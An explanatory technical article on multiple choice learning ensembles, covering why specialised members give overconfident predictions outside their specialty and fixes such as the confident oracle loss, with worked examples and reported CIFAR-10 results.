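# Overconfidence of specialised ensemble members outside their training specialty, and the proposed calibration fixes

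## Training an ensemble so that each member specialises

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models, called members, that all receive the same input. A simple rule, usually an average, combines their outputs into one prediction. In most ensembles every member learns from the whole dataset, but in multiple choice learning (MCL) each training example updates only the member, or the few members, that already predict it best. Each member therefore becomes a specialist, accurate on part of the dataset, usually some of the classes. On an example from another member's part, a specialist tends to give a wrong answer with high confidence, and a few such answers can spoil the average. Researchers have proposed several fixes since 2017, but they disagree about what a specialist should output outside its specialty: equal probability for every class, a confidence below some limit, or an explicit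 signal that the example belongs to another member.

### Confidence, and why people average it

A neural-network classifier produces one score for each class it can name. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and ship into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the largest probability, here dog, and the confidence is that probability, 0.67. About two thirds of many predictions made with 0.67 confidence should be right, but softmax doesn't guarantee this. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Softmax also has no option for "none of these". The probabilities always sum to one, so even for a photograph of a teapot, they are divided among dog, cat and ship.

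Averaging several classifiers helps when they make different mistakes. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, list the usual justifications. An average over members approximates the Bayesian ideal of averaging over all plausible models, a combination can represent functions that no single member can, and averaging reduces the effects of random starting weights and noisy training. They trained four copies of a small image network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and varied only the starting weights. A single copy classified 77.1% of the test pictures correctly, and the average of the four classified 80.7% correctly. When they instead trained the four networks on the loss of their averaged output, accuracy fell to 79.3% or lower. Every member then receives the same gradient (the direction in which to change its outputs),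 so the members lose the differences that make averaging useful.

Averaging probabilities also gives more influence to more confident members. Suppose that, given a picture of a dog, two members assign 0.55 to dog and 0.45 to cat, while a third assigns 0.99 to cat. The average for cat is 0.63, so the ensemble gets the wrong answer even though two of its three members were right.

### A sum over members or a minimum

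A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and training changes the model's weights to lower it. Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right class. The loss is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and 3.0 when the probability is 0.05.

Write $f_m$ for member $m$ of $M$, and $(x_i, y_i)$ for training image $i$ and its label. The independent ensemble, in which every member trains separately on everything, minimises a sum over members:

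$$L_{\text{IE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell\big(y_i, f_m(x_i)\big)$$

MCL minimises the oracle loss, which keeps only the smallest loss among the members:

$$L_{\text{O}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{m} \ \ell\big(y_i, f_m(x_i)\big)$$

The name refers to an imaginary judge who knows the right label and always picks the best member's answer.

Take three members, A, B and C, early in training, and a batch of two images, a dog and a ship.

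| | A | B | C | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog image: probability of "dog" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | | |
| Dog image: loss | 0.36 | 1.61 | 1.20 | 3.17 | 0.36 |
| Ship image: probability of "ship" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | | |
| Ship image: loss | 2.30 | 1.39 | 0.51 | 4.20 | 0.51 |

The independent loss for this batch is 7.37 and the oracle loss is 0.87, but the important difference is in their gradients. For cross-entropy, the gradient on each class score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The independent loss corrects all three members on both images, and it corrects the worst member most. For example, B's gradient on the "dog" score is 0.20 − 1 = −0.80, while A's is −0.30.

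Under the oracle loss, A wins the dog and C wins the ship. Suppose A's full answer on the dog was 0.70 dog, 0.20 cat, 0.10 ship. A step of size one raises its dog score by 0.30 and lowers the other two by 0.20 and 0.10, which takes "dog" from 0.70 to 0.79. The same step for C on the ship, starting from 0.60 ship, 0.25 cat, 0.15 dog, takes "ship" to 0.73. Real training changes the weights behind the scores, so the effect is less direct. The ship doesn't change A, the dog doesn't change C, and neither changes B. A is then more likely to win the next dog, so a small early lead grows into a specialty.

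Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues (2026), who use MCL to recommend products in *COMPOTE*, note that members that do badly early on, like B, can drop out of training for good. Perera, Letzelter and colleagues (2024) warn more generally in *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning* that this winner-takes-all rule can settle on a solution arbitrarily far from the best one. Their remedy, which COMPOTE adopts, is to share each update among the members at first and gradually concentrate it on the best one. Member $m$ gets a share proportional to $p_m^{1/\tau}$, where $p_m$ is its probability for the right label and $\tau$ is a "temperature" that falls during training. At $\tau = 1$, A, B and C would get 58%, 17% and 25% of the update from the dog image above. At $\tau = 0.1$, A would get more than 99.9%.

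### Where the method came from

Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli (2012), in *Multiple Choice Learning* (MCL), designed the oracle loss for systems where a later stage chooses among candidates, not for averaging. For example, a photo editor can offer several outlines of an object and let the user click on the best, and a sentence parser can pass several analyses to a second program that re-ranks them. The usual practice was to train a model for a single answer and then extract its highest-scoring outputs, but in their image-segmentation tests those outputs were nearly identical. So they trained a set of predictors and computed the loss only from the most accurate one, which lets the predictors hedge without being penalised for their diversity. They also noted as a drawback that once one prediction is right the loss is zero, "no matter what else is predicted". They distinguished MCL from ordinary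 ensembles because it passes on all the outputs instead of merging them into one answer.

Their training procedure alternates between two steps, much as k-means clustering does.

1. Hold the predictors fixed and assign each example to the predictor with the lowest loss on it.
2. Hold the assignments fixed and train each predictor to completion on its own examples.

The objective never rises from one round to the next and there are only finitely many assignments, so the procedure eventually stops, though possibly at a poor solution. Repeated retraining was practical because the predictors were support vector machines, an older kind of model that takes less computation to train, whereas a deep network can take weeks to train once.

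Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles*, removed the retraining. Their method runs every member on each small batch, finds the winner for each image, and updates only the winner, as in the step worked through above. This method, which some papers call sMCL, ran five times faster than five rounds of the 2012 procedure. The two performed about equally on small classification tasks, but the older one fell well behind on segmentation and image captioning, where it could reassign an example only after a whole round of training.

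The members' specialties emerge during training without anyone assigning them. In the 2015 experiments, which already used the batch-by-batch step, four networks split the ten CIFAR-10 classes almost completely among themselves. To evaluate this split, Lee and colleagues trained 100 ensembles on random splits of the labels and measured the share of test images that at least one member got right. The random splits scored between 87.6% and 94.7%, with a mean of 91.8%. MCL scored 93.1%, which is better than the average random split but worse than the best one.

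When the same team trained larger networks from scratch on ImageNet, a much bigger benchmark, MCL consistently failed to beat an ordinary ensemble. They blamed the difficulty of early learning and noisy gradients, which arise because each specialist learns from only a fraction of each batch. They solved the problem by starting from an already trained ensemble and accumulating gradients over five batches.

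### Overlap

Strict MCL gives each example to one member. The 2012 paper already allowed a looser rule, in which each example goes to the $K$ members with the lowest loss on it. With an indicator $v_i^m$ that equals 1 when member $m$ trains on example $i$ and 0 otherwise, the objective becomes

$$\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_i^m \, \ell\big(y_i, f_m(x_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_i^m = K \ \text{ for every } i.$$

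The overlap $K$ is the number of members updated on each example. In the worked example, $K = 2$ would update A and C on the dog and C and B on the ship, for a loss of 3.46. $K = 3$ forces every indicator to 1, so the objective becomes the independent loss, which is the sum over all members, 7.37.

At that end of the scale, all members are trained on the same problem. Guzman-Rivera and colleagues remark that their predictors then all learn the same mapping. But neural networks that start from different random weights reach different solutions, so an independent ensemble of them still gains from averaging.

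A larger overlap gives each member more data but makes it less specialised. In the four-network CIFAR-10 experiment, the share of images that at least one member got right fell from 93.1% at $K = 1$ to 92.6% at $K = 3$, and to 89.8% at $K = 4$, where the members no longer specialise.

### The measures

*Confident Multiple Choice Learning*, by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2017; a Korean group, separate from the American one of 2015 and 2016), defines two error rates for an ensemble. The top-1 error is the share of test inputs on which the class with the highest average probability across members is wrong. The oracle error is the share on which no member is right. Suppose the averaged answer is wrong on 30 of 100 images, and no member is right on five of those 30, but at least one member is right on every other image. The top-1 error is then 30% and the oracle error is 5%. A wide gap means that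 some member often has the right answer when the average is wrong. MCL lowers the oracle error but can leave the top-1 error very high.

Predictive entropy measures how spread out a single prediction is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy of a prediction over ten classes is 2.30 nats when every class gets a probability of 0.1, and 0.08 nats when one class gets 0.99 and the other nine share the remaining 0.01 equally. Low entropy means a confident prediction, whether right or wrong.

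The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. Several of the repairs use it as a penalty. From the uniform distribution $U$ to a prediction $P$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, P) = \sum_{c} U_c \ln \frac{U_c}{P_c}$$

For two classes this is 0 when $P$ is (0.5, 0.5), 0.51 when $P$ is (0.9, 0.1) and 1.61 when $P$ is (0.99, 0.01). It grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. Swapping $U$ and $P$ changes the value for (0.9, 0.1) from 0.51 to 0.37.

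Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 48 right. Its accuracy on these is 0.8, so the gap is 0.1. It makes another 40 at 0.6 confidence and gets 24 right, so the gap is zero. Its ECE is the weighted average of the two gaps, 0.06.

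AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures separation, meaning how well a confidence score ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. It equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If two familiar inputs score 0.99 and 0.90 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.95 and 0.60, three of the four familiar-unfamiliar pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.75. A score can separate the two groups without being calibrated. For example, a classifier that gives every familiar image 0.99 confidence and every unfamiliar image 0.98 has a perfect AUROC, but if the unfamiliar images belong to none of its classes, it is wrong about all of them at 98% confidence.

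### Own, unassigned and out-of-distribution inputs

If one member of a CIFAR-10 ensemble specialises in dogs and cats, it should classify pictures of those animals confidently and correctly.

The training set also contains pictures of ships, but training assigned them to another member. Kim, Jung and Park (2021), in *Auxiliary Class Based Multiple Choice Learning*, call these unassigned examples. An example is unassigned only relative to a particular member, and when $K = M$ every example is assigned to every member. Test images have no assignments, so researchers identify specialties by class. In the 2017 paper, Lee and colleagues counted a class as a member's specialty if the member correctly classified more than 90% of that class's test images.

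A photograph of a house number is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input for the whole ensemble, because no member has trained on digits and none of the ten labels is a digit. The 2017 paper used such photographs, from the SVHN (Street View House Numbers) dataset, to test networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

Under plain MCL, images of ships and house numbers are much alike for the dog-and-cat specialist, because neither contributes a gradient to it once the specialties have settled. But they call for different behaviour from the ensemble. Another member has learned to classify ships, so the specialist only has to not override that member's prediction, which top-1 error measures. No member has learned to classify house numbers, so all of them should have low confidence, which entropy and AUROC measure. A fix can directly penalise the specialist's confident predictions on ships, because the training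 set includes labelled ships. It doesn't include house numbers, so the low confidence learned on ships has to generalise to them.

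## Why a specialist is confident about examples it was not trained on

A specialist in dogs and cats tends to label a picture of a ship as a dog or a cat with high confidence. It would do little harm if it instead gave all ten classes about the same probability. Training on dogs and cats produces the confident answer as a side effect, and MCL never penalises it.

### No gradient from unassigned examples

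MCL updates only the member with the lowest loss on an image. Lee and colleagues noted in 2016 that the gradient for every other member is zero, however bad its answer. Suppose that, for an image of a ship, the ship specialist gives "ship" a probability of 0.97 and the dog-and-cat specialist gives it 0.001. Their losses are 0.03 and 6.9, but the oracle loss is just the 0.03, so the 6.9 has no effect on any weight. In an independent ensemble, the dog-and-cat specialist's answer would produce a gradient of −0.999 on the "ship" score, almost the largest possible.

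The error also tends to persist, because the more confidently a member classifies ships as dogs, the less likely it is to be assigned ship examples to train on.

Kim and colleagues conclude that overconfidence on unassigned examples occurs "by nature", because each member's loss comes only from its own examples. The missing penalty explains why the confidence persists, but not how it arises. A network with small random weights starts out giving each of ten classes a probability of roughly 0.1, for ships as for any other image. Training on its assigned examples then changes its predictions for ships too, because the same weights process every image.

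### Falling scores for the missing classes

*MAP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) analysed this side effect in federated learning, where many devices or institutions each train a copy of a model on private data and a server combines the copies. A specialised hospital, for example, has no records of some diseases, so its copy trains without those classes, much like an MCL specialist.

The last layer of a classifier holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class. The score of class $c$ is the inner product of $w_c$ with a feature vector $h$, which the earlier layers compute from the image. One training step on cross-entropy, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the vector to

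$$w_c + \eta \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (1 - p_{i,c})\, h_i \;-\; \eta \sum_{i:\, y_i \neq c} p_{i,c}\, h_i$$

The first sum pulls $w_c$ toward the features of images in class $c$, and the second pushes it away from the features of all other images. For a missing class the first sum is empty, so training only pushes $w_c$ away. Li and colleagues point out that $w_c$ becomes less accurate with every step.

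Training on a dog picture can lower the "ship" score of a ship picture. The training subtracts a positive multiple of the dog picture's features from the "ship" vector. Many networks compute their last features with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the inner product of the two pictures' features is zero or more. The subtraction therefore lowers the ship picture's "ship" score or leaves it unchanged, as long as the earlier layers don't change.

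Most classifiers also add a constant to each class's score, called the bias, which is the same for every image. Suppose all ten classes start with probability 0.1, and the classifier takes a training step of size one on a batch of one dog and one cat. The dog image raises the "dog" bias by 0.9 and lowers the other nine by 0.1, and the cat image does the same for "cat". Together, they raise the "dog" and "cat" biases by 0.8 each and lower those of the eight missing classes by 0.2 each. This change alone reduces the total probability of the missing classes from 0.80 to 0.60, for images of ships as much as for images of dogs. Later batches reduce it further, until it is almost zero.

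Softmax probabilities must sum to one, so any probability that "ship" and the other seven classes lose goes to "dog" and "cat". Once those eight classes have zero probability, the larger of the two remaining probabilities is at least 0.5. In general, the confidence of a specialist in $s$ classes is at least $1/s$, and a specialist in a single class gives that class a probability of 1 on every image.

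A two-class specialist usually gives its top class a probability well above 0.5. If only "dog" and "cat" have any probability left, the probability of "dog" is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap between their scores, and a gap of 3.5 is enough for 0.97. Training keeps widening the gap on real dogs and cats, because a wider gap always lowers the cross-entropy a little further. Nothing in training keeps the gap small on other pictures. The "dog" weight vector moves away from the features of cats but never from those of ships, since no ship contributes to its update. A ship still falls on one side of the learned boundary between dogs and cats, possibly far from it. The specialist's confidence reflects that distance, so it can be high even if the ship doesn't look like a dog.

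In 2017, Lee and colleagues trained specialists that fit this account. They applied MCL to five small convolutional networks, each with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and measured each network's accuracy on every class of the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Member | Accuracy on its own classes | Accuracy on each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | dog 97.0%, truck 97.4% | 0.0% |
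| 3 | airplane 93.6%, automobile 96.1%, cat 95.6% | 0.0% |
| 4 | deer 97.5%, ship 97.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | frog 97.7%, horse 97.2% | 0.0% |

Random guessing would get 10% of the images in each class right. An accuracy of 0.0% in all forty remaining combinations means the members practically never output the label of a missing class, even for a picture of that class. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration (2022)* reports the same pattern without MCL, where a client trained on its own data has almost zero accuracy on its missing classes.

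Lee and colleagues point out that the specialists beat independently trained networks on the specialists' own classes. For example, member 2 gets 97.0% of dogs right, compared with 75.0% to 77.5% for the independent networks. But member 2 only has to tell dogs from trucks, while an independent network also has to tell dogs from cats. Member 1 could reach 99.9% on birds by answering "bird" to every picture.

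### Narrow features and too little data

In the same paper, Lee and colleagues say that overconfidence can also come from learning too few features. A network trained only on frogs and roses can tell them apart by colour, so it may learn nothing else and then classify a red apple as a rose with high confidence. They suggest that this affects specialists more than ordinary members, because a specialist has fewer classes to distinguish and can manage with fewer features.

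The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it or measure which features the members relied on. They based a remedy on this explanation, in which members share some of their early features, and it reduced the ensemble's error. However, sharing could reduce error for other reasons. For instance, every member may benefit from features that other members learned on more varied images.

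In *Versatile Multiple Choice Learning and Its Application to Vision Computing*, the 2019 paper that introduced vMCL, Tian, Xu and colleagues describe overconfidence as a failure to generalise that is worst when training data are scarce. MCL makes data scarce because each member learns from only a fraction of the images. But 2015 results from Lee and colleagues suggest that missing classes matter far more than missing images. They tried bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the dataset. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images but still includes every class. With four small CIFAR-10 networks, bagging reduced the accuracy of the averaged answer from 80.7% to 78.4%, a loss they suspected came from confident wrong answers. MCL with $K = 1$ reduced the accuracy to 28.4%, though the comparison isn't clean because an MCL member gets only about a quarter of the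 images.

### ReLU networks far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a ReLU network, whether or not it is a specialist, approaches 1 as its input moves towards infinity in almost any direction.

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within region $l$, the network's scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$. We can scale an input $x$ by multiplying all its values by a growing number $\alpha$.

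1. The regions are convex, so the path $\alpha x$ can't return to a region it has left. There are finitely many of them, so from some point on the path stays in one region.
2. In that region the score of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V^l$. This is a straight line in $\alpha$.
3. The class with the steepest line pulls ahead of all the others by a gap that grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

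For example, suppose two classes have scores $0.5\alpha$ and $0.2\alpha + 1$. At $\alpha = 1$, the second class leads with a probability of 0.67. At $\alpha = 10$, the first class leads with a probability of 0.88, which rises to 0.9997 at $\alpha = 30$.

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, and max or average pooling. It requires that no $V^l$ has two identical rows, because the scores of two classes with the same row would differ by a constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. The theorem also requires that the input can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues say the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

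They did show that something similar can happen with images. They multiplied pictures of random noise by increasing factors until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1, which pushes most pictures outside the valid range of pixel values. When they forced the values back into that range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the pictures.

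A photograph of a ship, by contrast, has ordinary pixel values and often the same sky or background as pictures of birds and airplanes. The theorem puts no limit on how large $\alpha$ has to be, so it implies nothing about the confidence of a dog-and-cat specialist on a ship. It also applies equally to a network trained on all ten classes, so it can't explain why MCL members do so much worse on ships than independent ones.

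A second experiment by Hein and colleagues shows that a network can become less confident on inputs far from its training data while staying confident on inputs close to it. They retrained the CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on confident answers to noise pictures. Its mean confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs with different labels, its mean confidence fell only from 0.764 to 0.761. On photographs of house numbers it fell from 0.800 to 0.327, so the penalty also helped on some real photographs, but not on those most like the training set.

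The theorem also depends on softmax having no "none of these" option. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks (2023)* proves that adding an extra class of a particular form removes the effect, because the extra class dominates the original ones far from the data.

### How confident outsiders outweigh the right specialist

In a hypothetical ensemble, five members classify an image of a ship into one of ten classes. Member A, the ship specialist, gives "ship" a probability of 0.97. Members B and C, both airplane specialists, each give "airplane" 0.97. All three divide the remaining 0.03 equally among the other nine classes. Members D and E give every class 0.1.

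| | Ship | Airplane | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.970 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.003 | 0.970 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.003 | 0.970 | 0.003 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| E | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Average | 0.235 | 0.429 | 0.042 |

The ensemble answers "airplane", as would a majority vote among the three decided members. The oracle error on this example is zero because A is right. For "ship" to win, B and C would have to lower their confidence in "airplane" to about 0.53, if the probability removed from "airplane" went equally to the other nine classes.

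Two members can share a wrong answer like this only if they share a specialty, which happens when $K$ is above 1 or when the classes aren't divided cleanly between members. In the ensemble that Tian and colleagues trained with plain MCL, for example, one member classified 77.2% of birds correctly and another 45.6%. If the specialties don't overlap, as in the table of class accuracies above, five fully confident members predict five different classes. Each of those classes then has an average probability of about 0.2, and the ensemble's answer depends on tiny differences in confidence. If those differences were random, the ensemble would be wrong on 80% of images, and an ensemble of ten would be wrong on 90%.

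### The measured loss on CIFAR-10

MCL's actual errors are somewhat lower than that, but still very high. The 2017 experiment used 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and Lee and colleagues averaged the error rates over five runs. The five independent networks had an oracle error of 10.65% and a top-1 error of 15.34%. MCL reduced the oracle error to 4.40% but raised the top-1 error to 60.40%. So on more than half of the test images, at least one member was right and the average was wrong.

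They repeated the comparison with ten members and with larger overlaps. The table below orders their results by $K/M$, the average share of the training images that each member learns from.

| Ensemble | Share of images per member | Oracle error | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCL, 10 members, K = 1 | 10% | 0.00% | 76.88% |
| MCL, 5 members, K = 1 | 20% | 4.40% | 60.40% |
| MCL, 10 members, K = 2 | 20% | 1.46% | 49.31% |
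| MCL, 10 members, K = 3 | 30% | 1.52% | 22.63% |
| MCL, 5 members, K = 2 | 40% | 3.75% | 20.66% |
| MCL, 10 members, K = 4 | 40% | 1.82% | 17.61% |
| MCL, 5 members, K = 3 | 60% | 4.73% | 16.24% |
| MCL, 5 members, K = 4 | 80% | 5.83% | 15.65% |
| Independent, 5 members | 100% | 10.65% | 15.34% |
| Independent, 10 members | 100% | 9.26% | 15.34% |

The top-1 error falls steadily as the share of members trained on each image rises, but no version of MCL beats the independent ensemble. A larger $K$ helps because more members receive a gradient from each image, which leaves fewer to make confident errors on it. The members trained on an image also tend to agree on the right class, while the others spread their errors over several wrong ones.

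An oracle error of 0.00% may be only weak evidence that an ensemble has learned anything about images. On a ten-class problem, ten members that each always named a different class would also have an oracle error of zero. The measured top-1 error of 76.88% is lower than the 90% such an ensemble would get by chance, so the real members had learned something.

To check that confidence was the cause, Lee and colleagues plotted the predictive entropy of one MCL member. It was low on the member's own classes, as expected, but also on the other CIFAR-10 classes and on the house numbers of SVHN. They published this plot for only one member, but the error rates also suggest that members are overconfident outside their specialties. If the members not trained on an example's class had given close to uniform predictions, the right specialist would have determined the averaged prediction in nearly every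 case, and the top-1 error would have been close to the oracle error.

Larger networks didn't solve the problem. An MCL ensemble of five 20-layer residual networks had a top-1 error of 53.37%, while a single such network trained on all the data had 14.03%. Tian and colleagues reran plain MCL with a different small network and got 58.56% on CIFAR-10, against 15.74% for their independent ensemble. On CIFAR-100 the difference was smaller, 52.86% against 41.95%. Part of the reason may be that five members splitting a hundred classes have about twenty each, so their confidence can fall to about 0.05 instead of 0.5.

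The damage was also smaller when the members first learned all the classes. In the 2015 ImageNet experiment, Lee and colleagues started MCL from an already trained ensemble, and the accuracy of the average fell only from 60.3% to 55.2% over 3,000 steps. The smaller drop could also be due to ImageNet's thousand classes or the short extra training.

The same team tried a more direct intervention on CIFAR-10, adding the ordinary cross-entropy loss to the MCL loss so that every member again received a gradient from every image. The averaged answer was then 1% more accurate than that of a standard ensemble.

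## The case for making unassigned predictions uniform

In 2017, Lee and colleagues proposed confident multiple choice learning (CMCL), the first fix for members' overconfidence outside their specialty. They start from the principle that a member which has learned nothing about an image should not influence the ensemble's answer. A member with a softmax output cannot abstain, but a uniform prediction has the same effect when the ensemble averages its members' predictions.

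Suppose the ship specialist gives class $c$ a probability of $p_c$ on a picture of a ship, and the other $M-1$ members give every one of the $C$ classes $1/C$. The average for class $c$ is

$$\bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{M}\, p_c + \frac{M-1}{M} \cdot \frac{1}{C}$$

The second term is the same for every class, so the class with the highest $p_c$ also has the highest average. The ensemble therefore predicts the same class as the specialist, however many other members are outside their specialty. Any other fixed output would favour some class and could tip a close decision toward it.

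### The confident oracle loss

To get uniform predictions from outsiders, Lee and colleagues added a term to the MCL loss and called the result the confident oracle loss:

$$L_{\text{C}} = \min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big[ v_i^m \, \ell\big(y_i, P_m(y \mid x_i)\big) + \beta\,(1 - v_i^m)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, P_m(y \mid x_i)\big) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_i^m = 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

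As before, the indicator $v_i^m$ marks the member that trains on image $i$. The first term is that member's ordinary cross-entropy. The second term applies to every other member and penalises confidence using the KL divergence from the uniform distribution $U$ to the member's prediction $P_m$. The penalty has weight $\beta$, and $\beta = 0$ gives plain MCL.

In the earlier example, the ship specialist gave "ship" 0.97 on a picture of a ship, two airplane specialists each gave "airplane" 0.97, and two members were uniform. The oracle loss is 0.03, so MCL has almost nothing left to correct. At $\beta = 1$ the confident oracle loss is 5.70, because each airplane specialist adds 2.83.

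### Which member gets the image

CMCL assigns images batch by batch, as MCL does, but by a different rule. Write $\ell_m$ for member $m$'s cross-entropy on an image and $D_m$ for its divergence from uniform. If member $m$ gets the image, the image costs

$$\ell_m + \beta \sum_{n \neq m} D_n = \big(\ell_m - \beta D_m\big) + \beta \sum_{n=1}^{M} D_n$$

The last sum does not depend on which member gets the image, so the image goes to the member with the smallest $\ell_m - \beta D_m$. Plain MCL uses only $\ell_m$. The extra term favours members that are already confident, because assigning the image to one of them removes a large penalty.

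The difference can change the winner. In this example, two members early in training classify a picture of a ship, with ten classes and $\beta = 1$.

| | Prediction | $\ell_m$ | $D_m$ | $\ell_m - D_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ship 0.30, the other nine equal | 1.20 | 0.12 | 1.09 |
| B | ship 0.25, airplane 0.74, the other eight equal | 1.39 | 3.21 | −1.83 |

MCL would assign the ship to A, which has the lower loss. CMCL assigns it to B because the penalty for leaving A unassigned is only 0.12, while the penalty for leaving B unassigned would be 3.21.

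Lee and colleagues describe the winner as the most accurate member for the image, but this isn't always true under their rule. At $\beta = 1.25$, a value they tried, a member with 0.97 on a wrong class and the rest spread equally scores 2.16, while a uniform member scores 2.30. The lower score wins, so the confidently wrong member gets the image. This can't happen if another member is confidently right, since 0.97 on the right class scores −3.51. It also may not do much harm, because training then pushes the winner strongly toward the right label. But $\beta$ still affects which members specialise in what, as well as how unsure the unassigned members become.

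### The gradient on an outsider

The divergence from uniform can be written in terms of the class scores $z_c$, since $\ln p_c = z_c - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, P) = -\ln C - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \ln p_c = \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} z_c - \ln C$$

Its gradient on each score is

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, P)}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \frac{1}{C}$$

This is the cross-entropy gradient with a target of $1/C$ for every class instead of 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. If a member assigns "airplane" a probability of 0.97 on an image of a ship, the gradient is 0.87 on its "airplane" score and about −0.10 on each of the other nine scores, all multiplied by $\beta$. Under plain MCL, all ten gradients would be zero.

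The new gradient acts directly on what makes specialists overconfident. In plain MCL, a dog-and-cat specialist's updates only lower the scores of the eight missing classes. With the new gradient, each picture of a ship raises those scores and, if the member was calling ships dogs, moves the "dog" weight vector away from the features of ships. Changing the biases alone can't make the member confident on dogs and unsure on ships, so it has to learn features that distinguish its own classes from the others. It can learn these from real examples because every member now receives a gradient from every training image.

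### Two directions of the divergence

Lee and colleagues could have used the reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)$. It equals $\ln C$ minus the entropy of the prediction, as *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) derives, so with ten classes it cannot exceed about 2.30. Both directions were already in use for ordinary networks. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017), Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues showed that adding $D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, P)$ to the usual loss amounts to label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels. Adding $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)$ instead gives what they call the confidence penalty.

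Their formula for the gradient of the entropy makes the two easy to compare. The table is for ten classes, where one has the stated probability and the other nine share the rest equally.

| Largest probability | $D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, P)$ | Gradient on the top score | $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)$ | Gradient on the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.97 | 2.83 | 0.87 | 2.10 | 0.17 |
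| 0.9999 | 7.96 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.001 |

At a confidence of 0.97, the two penalties are similar in size, but the gradient is five times as large in the direction CMCL uses. As confidence approaches 1, CMCL's penalty grows without limit while its gradient levels off at 0.9, so it keeps reducing confidence without destabilising training. The reverse penalty levels off at 2.30 and its gradient vanishes, so it would have almost no effect on a member at 0.9999, the kind that does the most damage to the average.

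This is a good reason to prefer CMCL's direction for specialists, but it rests only on the formulas, because Lee and colleagues published no comparison of the two directions. The choice mattered little for ordinary networks. In Pereyra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, label smoothing reduced the error from 7.04% to 6.89%, and the confidence penalty reduced it to 6.77%. But every image in that experiment also came with its correct label, so the penalty never had to correct, by itself, a model that was confident about images outside its specialty.

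### Random labels

CMCL has two further components besides the loss. In the first, stochastic labelling, an outsider trains on a label drawn at random from all the classes, with ordinary cross-entropy. This works because the gradient of the penalty is an average over labels:

$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, P) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim U}\big[\nabla \ln P(\hat{y} \mid x)\big]$$

A single random label therefore gives the right gradient on average. For the member that assigns 0.97 to "airplane", the random label is "airplane" one time in ten, and the gradient on the "airplane" score is then −0.03. The other nine times, the gradient is 0.97. The mean is 0.9 × 0.97 − 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.87, the exact value from before.

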